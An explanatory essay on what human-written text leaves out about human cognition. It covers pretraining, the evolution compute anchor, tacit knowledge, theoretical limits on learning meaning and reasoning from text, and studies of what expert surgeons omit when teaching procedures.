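# What human-written text fails to record about human cognition

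## Why it matters what human text leaves out

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get most of their starting ability by imitating text that people wrote. That text is an incomplete record of the minds behind it. People do many things they cannot describe, and much of what their senses and muscles do is never written down. Writers seldom say why they cared about a subject, and they cut most of the reasoning that led to their conclusions. How much these omissions matter depends on what one expects the text to supply. One view is that human writing carries over into AI systems part of what natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce, so developers don't have to produce it again.

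### Pretraining

The imitation happens in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model learns to predict the next piece of a huge body of mostly human-written text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives a sentence to complete: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Suppose the model has seen only the word "Instead". It assigns a probability to every word that might follow. The next word is in fact "of", so the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make "of" more probable in that position. The model then predicts "turning" from "Instead of", and "left" from "Instead of turning", and so on up to the blank, where "right", "around" and "back" are all reasonable. (Real systems work with fragments of words, called tokens, but the principle is the same.)

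Early in training, the model's guesses are close to random. To guess well, the model needs parameters that capture some grammar and some facts about the world, for instance that someone who does not turn left may well turn right. But training scores the model only on the words, so where the woman was going, and why, matters only to the extent that it changes which word comes next.

A model goes through trillions of words in this way, according to OpenAI, and training one can occupy a supercomputer for months. Developers then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and reward instead of by imitation. These later stages build on what the model learned in pretraining.

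### What evolution's search may have cost

To estimate how much work imitation saves, we need to know roughly how much work there was to begin with. The best-known estimate comes from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The report was about when "transformative" AI might arrive, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra measured training effort in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and used facts about biology to guess how many FLOP such a system would need. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes all six of these guesses, or "anchors". The highest is the evolution anchor, which sets the requirement equal to the computation performed by all animal nervous systems from the first neurons to modern humans.

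The sum itself is short, and Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes it in full. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, which Cotra rounded to 10^16 seconds. For the number of animals and the computation in each, she looked at nematodes, tiny worms of which perhaps 10^21 are alive at any time. At an assumed 10^4 FLOP per second each, they perform about 10^25 FLOP every second between them. Seven billion humans, at 10^15 each, manage about 7 × 10^24, and for most of the period there were few humans or none. So she treated the average ancestor as a nematode:

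10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's ancestral population would have performed that much computation in under a minute.

Most of the 10^41 FLOP comes from evolution's search for the learning process that a child uses. Cotra also had a "lifetime anchor", which counts only what one human brain computes while growing up: 10^15 FLOP per second for thirty years, or about 10^24 FLOP in all. On these figures, the search took 10^17 times as much computation as one childhood. Cotra explained to the interviewer Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that evolution had searched the space of possible minds to arrive at the child's learning process, and "maybe we need to do all of that work". She thought it unlikely that developers would have to repeat the search, and gave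 the evolution anchor a weight of 10%.

In 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* used energy to estimate how much computation evolution performed. It built on Ege Erdil's proposal to treat the Earth as a computer that runs on sunlight. Erdil converted the planet's energy income into computation using Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. After rough downward corrections, he arrived at about 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the performance of a human body, measured as the food energy a person consumes divided by the computation that person's brain performs. Most sunlight never powers a nervous system, so assuming that all of it was used this efficiently should overstate what evolution computed. The result is therefore an upper bound, about 2 × 10^40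 FLOP. Counting only the energy that the brain uses gives 6 × 10^40. Ahuja and Schmidt's own best guesses are much lower, between 10^37 and 10^38.

An upper bound five times smaller than Cotra's figure is close to agreement on this scale, but the two calculations are not very independent. Both need a number for a brain's computing power, and Ahuja and Schmidt note that published estimates of it run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second. They also call the conversion of biology into FLOP "very weird", which seems fair.

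Sempere objects instead that the anchor counts the neurons but omits the environment they were responding to. A program that learns the board game Go has to keep track of the board as well as its own workings, and rerunning evolution would likewise require simulating an environment. The compute needed depends on how detailed that environment must be. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for a billion years would add about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is negligible compared with 10^41. A blogger estimated that simulating living things and their surroundings atom by atom would take 10^60 FLOP. After about twenty hours on the problem, Ahuja and Schmidt gave up on narrowing the range. Also, anyone who asks how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence lives on a planet where it succeeded. If that took luck, a typical rerun would need more compute,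 by a factor that Erdil put at up to a million.

Cotra's report centred its forecast on the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, describes as no longer plausible. The main error was her assumption that better algorithms would make computation go about 30% further each year, when the real figure was nearer 200%. That mistake lies outside the evolution anchor, which can still serve as a rough measure of how large a search developers would face if they had to start where evolution did.

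### The imitation shortcut

Natural selection shaped human brains, and the text people write carries traces of their thinking. A system that predicts this text well may therefore gain some of the same abilities as those brains, without anyone having to search for them. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called pretraining a "crappy evolution" in this sense when he spoke to Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

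The shortcut has a weak point apart from what the text leaves out. In Cotra's account, evolution arrived at a way of learning that babies are born with. Human text is mostly the product of that learning in adults, and a model trained on it may or may not acquire the way of learning needed to produce more.

The inherited share is the part of what evolution produced that an AI system gets from human data and so does not have to find by search. If text recorded everything that minds do, this share might be close to the whole. Text doesn't record everything, so we need to ask how large the share is.

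A crude calculation shows why the answer matters. Suppose the share were simply a fraction of the 10^41 FLOP. Inheriting 99% would still leave 10^39 FLOP of searching, about two trillion times the computation that went into Grok 4. A single run of that size could cover the remainder only if the share fell short of the whole by no more than five parts in a thousand trillion.

Nobody should take this calculation literally, because it rests on two unlikely assumptions. One is that every part of a mind took evolution the same effort per unit, and the other is that engineers would have to search for the missing parts as blindly as natural selection did. The calculation does show that counting how much is missing is not useful, so the gaps have to be examined by kind. A large gap may be easy to close another way, with a camera or a few thousand hours of practice in a simulator, while a small one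 might be the part that took evolution longest. It also matters whether a model can infer what writers left unsaid, as human readers do all the time.

### Four gaps

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, and is often summed up by his remark that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick a friend out of a crowd at a glance, but any description they give would also fit many strangers. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, mentions that the British police kept slides of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, and that even then the picture was only one clue among others.

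Polanyi explained this in terms of attention. When people recognise a friend, they rely on the shape of the eyes and mouth but attend to the friend. They can report what they attend to, but they know what they rely on only through its contribution to the whole, and it stops making that contribution when they attend to it directly. For example, someone who repeats the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound will notice the meaning fade. Polanyi thought the same was true of medical diagnosis and the classification of insects, where students have textbooks but still need years of practice beside an expert. If he is right, writers left this knowledge out mainly because they could not put it into words, rather than because they were lazy or short of space.

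Sensorimotor skill overlaps with this. Polanyi's example is riding a bicycle, which a person can do well with no idea how they stay upright. Someone could study the rider and write down the movements that the rider cannot describe, and Polanyi granted that such motion studies help in training. But a learner who has mastered each movement separately still has to discover how to combine them, a difficulty that recognizing a face does not pose. When a teacher's instructions work, it is partly because the pupil tries things out until the words make sense, and so learns something the teacher never managed to say. A model that has only the instructions cannot try them out.

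Text can also leave out what motivated the writer. A restaurant review might record that the soup was cold and the waiter slow, but not that the reviewer had saved for months for the evening or arrived in a foul mood, though either might be why the review exists. The same is true of more serious writing. According to the overview *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, Polanyi held that "passions" drive the hunches and guesses of people exploring a problem, and that these need not take a form anyone could state as a proposition. Writers often describe their feelings and motives at length, but text doesn't record how motives affect, from moment to moment, what a person thinks is worth pursuing and when they give up.

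Human text also leaves out unwritten steps, which are the inferences, background knowledge and failed attempts that led to a text but do not appear in it. For example, mathematicians often write "clearly" when they skip a step, as in "n² is even, so clearly n is even." The reader has to supply the reason, which is that an odd number has the form 2k + 1, and its square, 4k² + 4k + 1, is also odd. The writer knew this step but judged that the audience did not need it, and could write it out in a line if asked. Failed attempts at the proof are harder to recover, because the writer may have forgotten them and thrown away the notes.

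The remedy depends on whether people could have written the missing part down. If they could have, developers can pay them to do so, or can collect drafts and working notes. If not, more text of the same sort will not help, and a model has to infer the missing part, get it from recordings or sensors, or learn it through its own trial and error.

### Omission and distortion

Some gaps in human text are worse than omissions, because the text describes cognition wrongly. Polanyi says a cyclist may have not the slightest idea how he keeps his balance, "or even an entirely wrong or grossly imperfect idea of it", and still happily go on cycling. A cyclist with the wrong idea may write a confident but mistaken manual, whereas one with no idea writes nothing on the subject.

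Polanyi also describes an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but when the experimenters asked them to identify the syllables, they named the wrong ones. A written account by these subjects would have misdescribed a skill they had.

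Text can give a distorted picture of the world even when every sentence in it is true. If people mostly write about what is unusual, because they assume readers already know what is usual, then how often something appears in text may not match how often it happens. This effect is known as reporting bias.

An omission leaves a model short of information that it may be able to get elsewhere, but a distortion trains it toward error, because pretraining rewards agreement with the text whether or not the text is accurate. A model that predicts cyclists' manuals perfectly will reproduce their errors, and training on more manuals will only make it reproduce them more reliably. Correcting these errors requires another source, such as a physics textbook or an actual bicycle.

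Several kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the inherited share. Theorists can ask whether, and under what conditions, a hidden process can be recovered from its written results. Psychologists who study experts can measure how much an ordinary explanation leaves out. Comparisons of models with people indicate how much models learn despite these omissions, and training experiments that restore missing steps indicate whether their absence was limiting the model. Work on robots tests how useful text is when the task is physical. Clinical cases of people who lack a sense or a normal capacity for feeling help show whether a mind needs it at all. Only forecasters try to convert any of this into an amount of computation, and they have to take their assumptions from the other work.

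## When a hidden process can be learned from its written results

Whether a language model can infer what a writer left unsaid depends on how the missing part affected the words. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) describes web text as the compressed outcome of a much longer thought process. One example in the paper is the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's line "GPT-4 is humanity's butterfly". Hinton was drawing on what he knew about how OpenAI trained GPT-4, and on an analogy with metamorphosis. A reader without that background gets little from the sentence.

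### Text as the product of hidden thought

As a formula, the idea is

p(x) = Σ_z p(z) p(x | z)

Here x is a piece of text and z is the hidden state behind it, such as the writer's beliefs, mood and reasoning. The term p(z) is the probability that a writer is in that state, and p(x | z) is the probability that a writer in that state produces the text. Σ_z means adding up the product of these two terms over every possible hidden state. The total, p(x), is how often the text occurs across all writers, which a model learns to estimate in pretraining.

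*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) uses the same formula, with the writer's beliefs as the hidden part. Its sample text is "We swung our swords. That was ever so long ago." Either a legendary Viking or a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker could write this, but the Viking is more likely to. The model receives only the sentences, not the writer's identity.

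A model predicts text from left to right, so the more useful version of the formula is the one for the next word:

p(next | so far) = Σ_z p(z | so far) p(next | z, so far)

The words so far change the probability of each hidden state, which changes the prediction of what comes next. Suppose half of all restaurant reviewers arrive in a foul mood and complain in nine sentences out of ten, while the rest complain in one out of ten. A model that ignores mood gives every sentence a 50% chance of being a complaint. A model that tracks mood also starts at 50%, but after one complaint it raises the chance of a foul mood to 90%, and so the chance of a second complaint to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

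In pretraining, a model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. On the second sentence, the loss averages 1 bit for the model that doesn't track mood and 0.68 bits for the one that does. Training therefore pushes the parameters toward tracking mood, even though nobody labelled any review with the reviewer's mood.

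Training gives a model only a limited push to track the hidden mood. After two complaints the forecast is 89%, and further complaints can never raise it above 90%. The model can't learn the reason for the bad mood unless that reason also affects the words. It could also forecast just as well by keeping a running tally of complaints, without anything that deserves to be called an idea of mood, because training rewards the forecast regardless of which internal state produces it.

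### When predicting is harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a system trained on human text can end up with more ability than the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, as in "8633, 89, 97". Whoever made the list chose two primes and multiplied them. A model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict what follows, which is far harder than multiplying when the numbers are large. Similarly, a model has to predict a paper's results section from its methods, while the scientists learned the results by running the experiment. A model also has to predict mistakes that the writers made without foreseeing them.

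Yudkowsky credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with a short version of the argument, which is that learning to predict text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow".

This shows that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, but not how far any actual model gets. When readers disputed his wording, Yudkowsky said he had meant the claim about the task. A model that can't factor large numbers loses only a few bits on the occasional list of primes, so training will use its limited capacity where it improves prediction more. One reviewer of the post complained that it describes the task and then draws a conclusion about the model. The reviewer also thought the question was academic by 2024, because developers were by then training models on much more than human text.

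The argument is less encouraging for the unwritten steps of reasoning. Much of the text on the internet took its authors hours or days to write, but a model has to predict each word with a fixed amount of computation, which Yudkowsky loosely put at 200 sequential steps for GPT-4. Training rewards the model for reaching the author's conclusion, but the model has little computation with which to repeat the author's reasoning. Yudkowsky also expected that a system trained this way would not think as people do. If so, a model may produce a writer's words through a different process from the writer's, and inherit less of human cognition than its output suggests.

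### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone, however much it reads. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent that someone uses it to convey. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it, and a system that has seen only expressions has nothing to connect them to.

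"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates its argument with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it learns to predict accurately how B will reply to each of A's messages. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

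The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks how it worked for B, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", which is what B used to say in response to similar-looking messages. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are and has nothing useful to send.

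Bender and Koller tried a version of A's plea on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, so the story poorly predicted what such systems would be able to say. Their success doesn't cleanly refute Bender and Koller's argument, because developers also train chatbots on pictures and human feedback, and Bender and Koller allowed that data of this sort could teach meaning. But much of the advice was always available in text, because people have written at length about bears and sticks, while the octopus had only the correspondence of two people.

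Bender and Koller's claim about reference is harder to dismiss. The octopus could not pick a coconut out of a pile of objects. They make the same point with an imagined model trained on English text and, separately, on a large collection of unlabelled photographs. If asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping, the model could not tell which shapes the word "dogs" refers to. They also imagine a model that is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but never on a program's output, and is then asked to run a program.

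Critics replied that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that specify what other code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner could in principle get the meaning of Java from these. But they said its developers would first have to equip it to recognise tests as tests, and it would then have partial grounding as well as form. This concession weakens their argument considerably. If a statement inside a text can count as grounding, ordinary prose may contain plenty of it, since people mostly try to say true things.

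Stevan Harnad, the cognitive scientist who named the "symbol grounding problem", accepts that words can get their meaning from other words. In *Language writ large* (2025), he calls this indirect grounding and argues that it depends on direct grounding through the senses and movement, which language models lack entirely. He thinks ChatGPT does not understand, but he is surprised at how well it does and suspects that language at this scale has built-in constraints that help it. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that a model trained on text alone can capture the essential parts of linguistic meaning, and that the way to find out whether it does is to examine its internal representations. Potts, Icard and colleagues, in their section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), knew of no decisive reason to think such models could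 never understand language, but also saw no assurance that they would.

Some of this disagreement is about which meaning is at stake. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates the standing meaning of an expression from what a speaker intends by it on a particular occasion. Millions of writers share the standing meaning of "coconut", so their sentences constrain it from many directions. A private intention may have only one sentence to show for itself. (How much text-only models know about the look and feel of things is a question for measurement.)

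### What can be proved about form and meaning

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, put the exchange about unit tests in mathematical terms. They gave an imaginary learner more help than any body of text could. The learner can name two expressions and a context, and is told truthfully whether the expressions have the same value in that context. They asked whether it can learn to tell, for every pair of expressions in a language, when the two are equal.

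A hidden process can be learned from its written results if each expression has the same value wherever it appears. In simple arithmetic, for instance, "2 + 6" is 8 in any formula. For each expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value. Two expressions have the same value exactly when their searches stop at the same string.

Once values depend on context, the learner can fail. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages, each with its own secret number M, whose programs test whether a written number n is less than M. Suppose the learner asks whether "n < M" has the same value as "True" when n is ten, a thousand and a billion, and the answer is yes each time. M could still be infinite, or it could be a billion and one. The learner has to stop asking at some point, and M could always be just above the largest n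 it tried.

The impossibility is real but narrow, because it depends on requiring a perfect answer for every n, however large. If n has an upper limit, Merrill and colleagues note, the learner can find M quickly by repeatedly halving the range. The proof also applies to any learner limited to these questions, including people. Merrill and colleagues didn't prove anything about natural language, though they expected it to be harder than code.

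A year later, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen obtained a positive result for entailment, the relation between two sentences when the second must be true if the first is. They began with an artificial speaker who chooses at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose John is equally likely to have zero, one, two or three cats, and the language has three sentences: "John has no cats", "John has a cat" and "John has at least two cats". A speaker who knows that John has two or three cats can say either of the last two sentences. Across all four cases, the probability of saying "at least two cats" and then "a cat" is 1/8, the same as the probability of saying "at least two cats" twice. The probability of "a cat" followed by "at least two cats" is also 1/8, but the probability of "a cat" twice is 3/8, because a speaker who knows that John has exactly one cat can only say "a cat".

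They proved that sentence a entails sentence b exactly when p(ab) = p(aa), where p is the frequency of a text and ab is the text in which b follows a. Someone who knew only these frequencies could tell that having two cats means having a cat, and that the reverse doesn't hold.

Real people don't choose true sentences at random. The more realistic speakers in the paper try to be informative and brief, following principles of conversation set out by the philosopher Paul Grice, and for them the rule becomes

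p(ab) / p(a, end) = p(bb) / p(b, end)

where "end" means that the speaker stops. Each side compares adding b with saying nothing more. If a already implies b, adding b is as pointless as saying b twice.

The proof assumes a model that knows the probabilities exactly. Estimating them by counting would take about 10^10 sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, for entailments between four-word sentences, and 10^17 for ten-word sentences. A model that generalises might need fewer, but the rule relies on the probability of repeating a sentence word for word. Almost nobody does this, so ordinary training does little to make a model's estimate of that probability accurate.

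Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested the rule on real models, including GPT-2 and several versions of Llama. The models' scores separated entailed from non-entailed sentences well above chance on several standard collections. But the theory predicts that people avoid saying what they have already implied, and the models assigned such sentences higher probabilities than others, not lower. People do repeat themselves, perhaps partly because they are explaining what they mean. Merrill and colleagues took runs of six sentences and checked whether the sixth followed from the first five. It did in 0.24% of cases on Wikipedia and 1.88% in a collection of news articles, whereas speakers who followed Grice's principles would do this no more than about once in 100,000 sentences.

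So the assumption about speakers was wrong, but the models had still learned something about entailment. On the same collections, the better a model was at predicting text, the better its probabilities indicated entailment, as we would expect from the hidden-variable account. But what is hidden here is what sentences mean and what their writers believe, and we learn little from the result about how the writers reached those beliefs.

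### Two ways to write 17 × 24 = 408

In their most general theorem, Merrill and colleagues (2022) drop their assumptions about how people speak. They show that a perfect model of text determines any relation of meaning, provided that for any two different interpretations of the language, some text is more probable under one than the other. They do not say how to extract the relation from the model. The same condition applies to thought processes, and cases that fail it are easy to think of.

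Two people write "17 × 24 = 408", one by working it out and the other by remembering it. Call these hidden processes z₁ and z₂. By Bayes' rule, reading a text x multiplies the odds of z₁ over z₂ by p(x | z₁) / p(x | z₂). If each text has the same probability under z₁ as under z₂, this factor is always 1, and a reader's odds stay the same no matter how much they read. Either process is enough for someone who only wants to imitate the text.

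A harder problem can easily show which person calculates and which relies on memory. If both are asked for 17 × 2,439, the one who relies on memory will probably be stuck. Mistakes can also reveal a person's method unintentionally. Someone calculating 17 × 24 who forgets to carry the 2 when working out 17 × 4 gets 48 instead of 68, and then 388 for the full product. Someone with a faulty memory might give 432, which is 18 × 24.

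The situation is more worrying when the two processes would produce different texts, but the texts developers collected happen to fit both. A model that memorised the answers would then match the training data perfectly but fail on new problems. Whether the model learns to calculate depends on which solution is easier to reach through training.

### Ten bits out of thirty

Sometimes text fully determines the hidden process and a model still can't learn it. The standard example is parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. Suppose each line of a text contains 30 bits (zeros and ones) followed by an answer. The answer is 1 if ten fixed positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, and the text doesn't list the ten positions.

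There are 30,045,015 ways to choose ten positions out of 30. A learner that has nine of them right and one wrong does no better than chance, because its prediction is wrong whenever the position it missed and the one it wrongly included hold different bits, which happens half the time.

This prevents gradient training from working. Gradient training, the usual method, calculates which slight change to each parameter would improve the predictions. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves that, for parities, the variance of the calculated change across the possible rules is at most G²/N, where N is the number of candidate rules and G reflects how sensitive the network's output is to its parameters. When N is 30 million, the calculated changes are almost the same whichever ten positions count. The bound holds for any network design, so a larger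 network doesn't solve the problem. In the paper's experiment, where any subset of the positions might count, a small network did no better than chance at around 30 bits.

Now suppose the writers show their work by writing down the running parity after each relevant position. The first value is a copy of one of the 30 bits, so the learner has 30 candidates. The right bit always matches the written value, while the others match about half the time. The second value combines the first with one more bit, which leaves 29 candidates, and each later step leaves one fewer. Over ten steps, the learner checks 255 candidates instead of 30 million, and about fifteen lines of text are enough to identify all ten positions.

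The answers alone determine the rule, so the steps added no missing information. Each position has an unknown value, 1 if the position counts and 0 if it doesn't. Each line is then an equation in 30 unknowns, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and a few dozen lines are normally enough to solve for all of them with school algebra. The answers must be free of errors, since a single wrong one can make the whole solution wrong. A model trained by gradient descent can go through the same lines many times without finding the rule.

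Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that the number of training updates needed to learn a parity over half the bits of a string grows only polynomially with the length of the string if the text includes intermediate parities, and exponentially if it doesn't. The proof covers a simple recurrent network, so they also tested a transformer, the design behind current language models. On 32-bit strings, it learned the task easily with the intermediate parities, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million updates.

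Others have since proved similar results for transformers. Kim and Suzuki's *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) shows that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single update if the training text supplies the intermediate values. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) shows that written steps also exponentially reduce the number of examples needed.

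Despite the negative results, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that gradient training can learn parities efficiently if it uses small enough batches of examples and starts from specially constructed parameters. Nobody starts a language model that way, but the proof means that the obstacle is how networks are ordinarily trained, rather than the use of gradients itself.

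Wies and colleagues also showed that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, there are functions that a computer can evaluate quickly but that no efficient algorithm can learn from inputs and answers alone. A neural network can learn all of these functions if the text includes enough intermediate steps.

Parity is an extreme case, chosen because getting partway to the answer doesn't help predict it. Most human reasoning is probably easier to learn from its results, since someone who half understands an argument can usually predict its conclusion better than someone who doesn't understand it. Still, missing steps can make less contrived tasks harder to learn too. Wies and colleagues cite an experiment on adding eight-digit numbers, in which a model got about 35% right when it trained on problems and answers alone, and more than 99% when the training text included the intermediate calculations.

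Human writers show some of their steps but not all. Wies and colleagues supplied more intermediate values for longer problems, and left open whether a few would be enough. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies a different shortage, in which most training examples give only the bits and their parity, while a small share include all the working. Training on this mixture with next-token prediction and then switching to reinforcement learning can succeed even when worked examples are rare. This is encouraging because the internet resembles this mixture more than it resembles a textbook.

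### Three cases

If an omission leaves no trace in text, the probability of every text is the same whatever the hidden process was, so neither more text nor a better learner will help. This condition is hard to meet, because the process must make no difference to anything anyone writes, including their mistakes. When one person remembers an answer and another calculates it, the difference between them meets the condition only if we stipulate that they never write anything different. A coconut's appearance doesn't meet it, because people describe coconuts, although a description may not be enough to recognise one.

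Other omissions leave evidence that is hard to learn from, as with parity. The text contains enough information to determine what was left out, but ordinary training can't use it without the intermediate steps or a different way of learning. Polished arguments are the obvious place to look for such omissions, because their authors removed the steps on purpose. Training on reconstructed thoughts is an attempt to restore those steps.

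A model readily learns to infer some things that text leaves out, such as a reviewer's mood, because even a rough guess at them makes the next words easier to predict. Entailment seems to be at least partly one of these things, since models learned it without anyone teaching it to them.

A hidden process that can't be learned from its written results can become learnable once people write more down. If a proof skips too many steps to learn from, a few students' worked solutions may be enough to fill them in.

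## What people leave out when they explain or publish

To measure what an explanation leaves out, researchers need to know what it should have contained. That is rarely possible with private thoughts, but surgeons can list the steps of an operation, and a suitable laboratory can try to repeat an experiment from the published paper. Studies of both kinds have found large omissions and give some idea of how much of the missing material people could have written down.

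### Three surgeons and a list of 46 steps

A cricothyrotomy is an emergency operation for someone who cannot get air through the throat. The surgeon cuts through a membrane at the front of the neck and inserts a tube. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three experts teaching the operation. They compared what the experts said with a reference list of 46 steps they had compiled with the help of three more surgeons.

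On average, the experts left out 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge on the list (71%), 14 of the 27 actions (51%) and 3.6 of the 5 decisions (73%). They explained how to carry out only 3.6 of the 27 actions (13%). A teacher who tells students to make an incision, for example, has told them what to do, but not how to do it. *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues, 2011) includes a checklist for the same operation that gives the missing details. The cut should be vertical and 1.5 to 2.5 centimetres long, and the surgeon's other hand should be holding the windpipe steady.

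The three experts then went through cognitive task analysis, a structured interview that draws out the steps and decisions an expert leaves out of an ordinary explanation. They first gave an unprompted account, which covered 20 of the 46 steps (44%), barely more than the total of about 18 from the lesson figures above. Once the interviewer began to prompt them, the total rose to 31 (66%).

Three surgeons is a tiny sample. The 73% for decisions means that they missed about eleven of fifteen opportunities to mention a decision. The percentages might well have been quite different at another hospital.

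Still, an earlier study of colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera, found much the same. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) told three surgeons with reputations as outstanding teachers to think out loud and be as thorough as possible while they taught. This instruction addressed the objection that good teachers leave things out deliberately to avoid swamping a beginner. The most thorough surgeon explained how to do half of the 26 steps on the researchers' checklist and mentioned 43% of the decisions. The other two explained 30% and 26% of the steps, and mentioned 25% and 38% of the decisions.

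These figures probably make the lessons look worse than they were. Some items on the checklist, such as getting the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, hardly need explaining. The trainee was also watching, whereas someone reading a transcript would have only the words.

### Why experts skip steps

Sullivan's group attributed the omissions to automatization. A beginner attends to each step of a task in turn. After years of practice the steps run together and no longer need attention, and an expert who doesn't notice them can't report them. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, compared this to running a computer program in compiled form, which is much faster but leaves no intermediate results to inspect.

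In their account, people can report what passes through short-term memory, which holds perhaps four items at once. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head can report the 315 they got from 7 × 45, because they had to hold it in mind while they worked out the rest. The same person can't report how they know that 3 + 4 is 7, because the answer comes to mind without any steps they notice.

Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment that comes close to testing the idea. Dean and Martin had people memorise lists of pairs. Anyone who knew from earlier lists that A went with B, and B with C, could use B as a stepping stone to learn that A went with C. Most people said they had used at least one stepping stone. A group that rehearsed the final list ten more times reported stepping stones significantly less often.

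The surgical studies are weaker evidence for automatization, because nobody recorded how the same surgeons explained the operation when they were new to it. The surgeons also supplied many of the missing steps when an interviewer asked the right question, although Sullivan and colleagues write that experts have "literally lost access" to them. The surgeons may have remembered these steps all along and not thought to mention them, or they may have inferred on the spot what they must have been doing.

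### What questions can recover

Some knowledge looks tacit only because nobody has asked for it. The airway experts left 26 steps out of their unprompted accounts and supplied 11 of them when prompted. They still left out the other 15, but some surgeon must have been able to state those steps, or they would not be on the list.

Someone who reads several experts may learn many more of the steps than someone who reads one. Suppose six surgeons each describe 44% of the steps, and each forgets steps independently of the others. The chance that all six omit a given step is 0.56⁶, or about 3%, so together they would cover about 97% of the list. But experts have all practised the same movements, so automatization would tend to make them forget the same steps. If all six forget the same 26 steps, six accounts are no better than one. The published averages don't show which case is closer to the truth,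 though the difference matters a lot for a model that reads thousands of accounts of the same task.

The lists also omit anything that no surgeon put into words. One entry on the colonoscopy list is "Determine how much you can push without causing harm". The interviews established that surgeons make this decision, but the entry gives no amount, and it is hard to see what amount a surgeon could give, since they presumably learn it by feel. The omission rates therefore measure only the knowledge that surgeons could have stated but didn't, and exclude the kind Polanyi described, which can't be put into words.

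Steps recovered in this way do help learners. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and trainee surgeons to the usual course on cricothyrotomy or to one based on interviews with six surgeons. Examiners who didn't know which course each person had taken watched them operate on a model and marked them out of 19. The average was 17.75 for the new course and 15.14 for the usual one, although the two groups did not differ significantly on a test of what they knew about the procedure. The examiners' checklist came from the same interviews as the new course, which gave that course some advantage. Students on the usual course, who had a lecture, a demonstration and supervised practice, still earned about 80% of the marks, so watching and trying may have made up for much of what their teacher left unsaid.

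The interviews take a long time. Sullivan's group estimated that the colonoscopy analysis took about 30 hours, and trained analysts generally need 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of expertise. A hospital can spend that much time on an important operation, but doing the same for everything people know how to do would be much harder.

### Reasons people give for what they did

When people don't know why they did something, they often give a reason anyway. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

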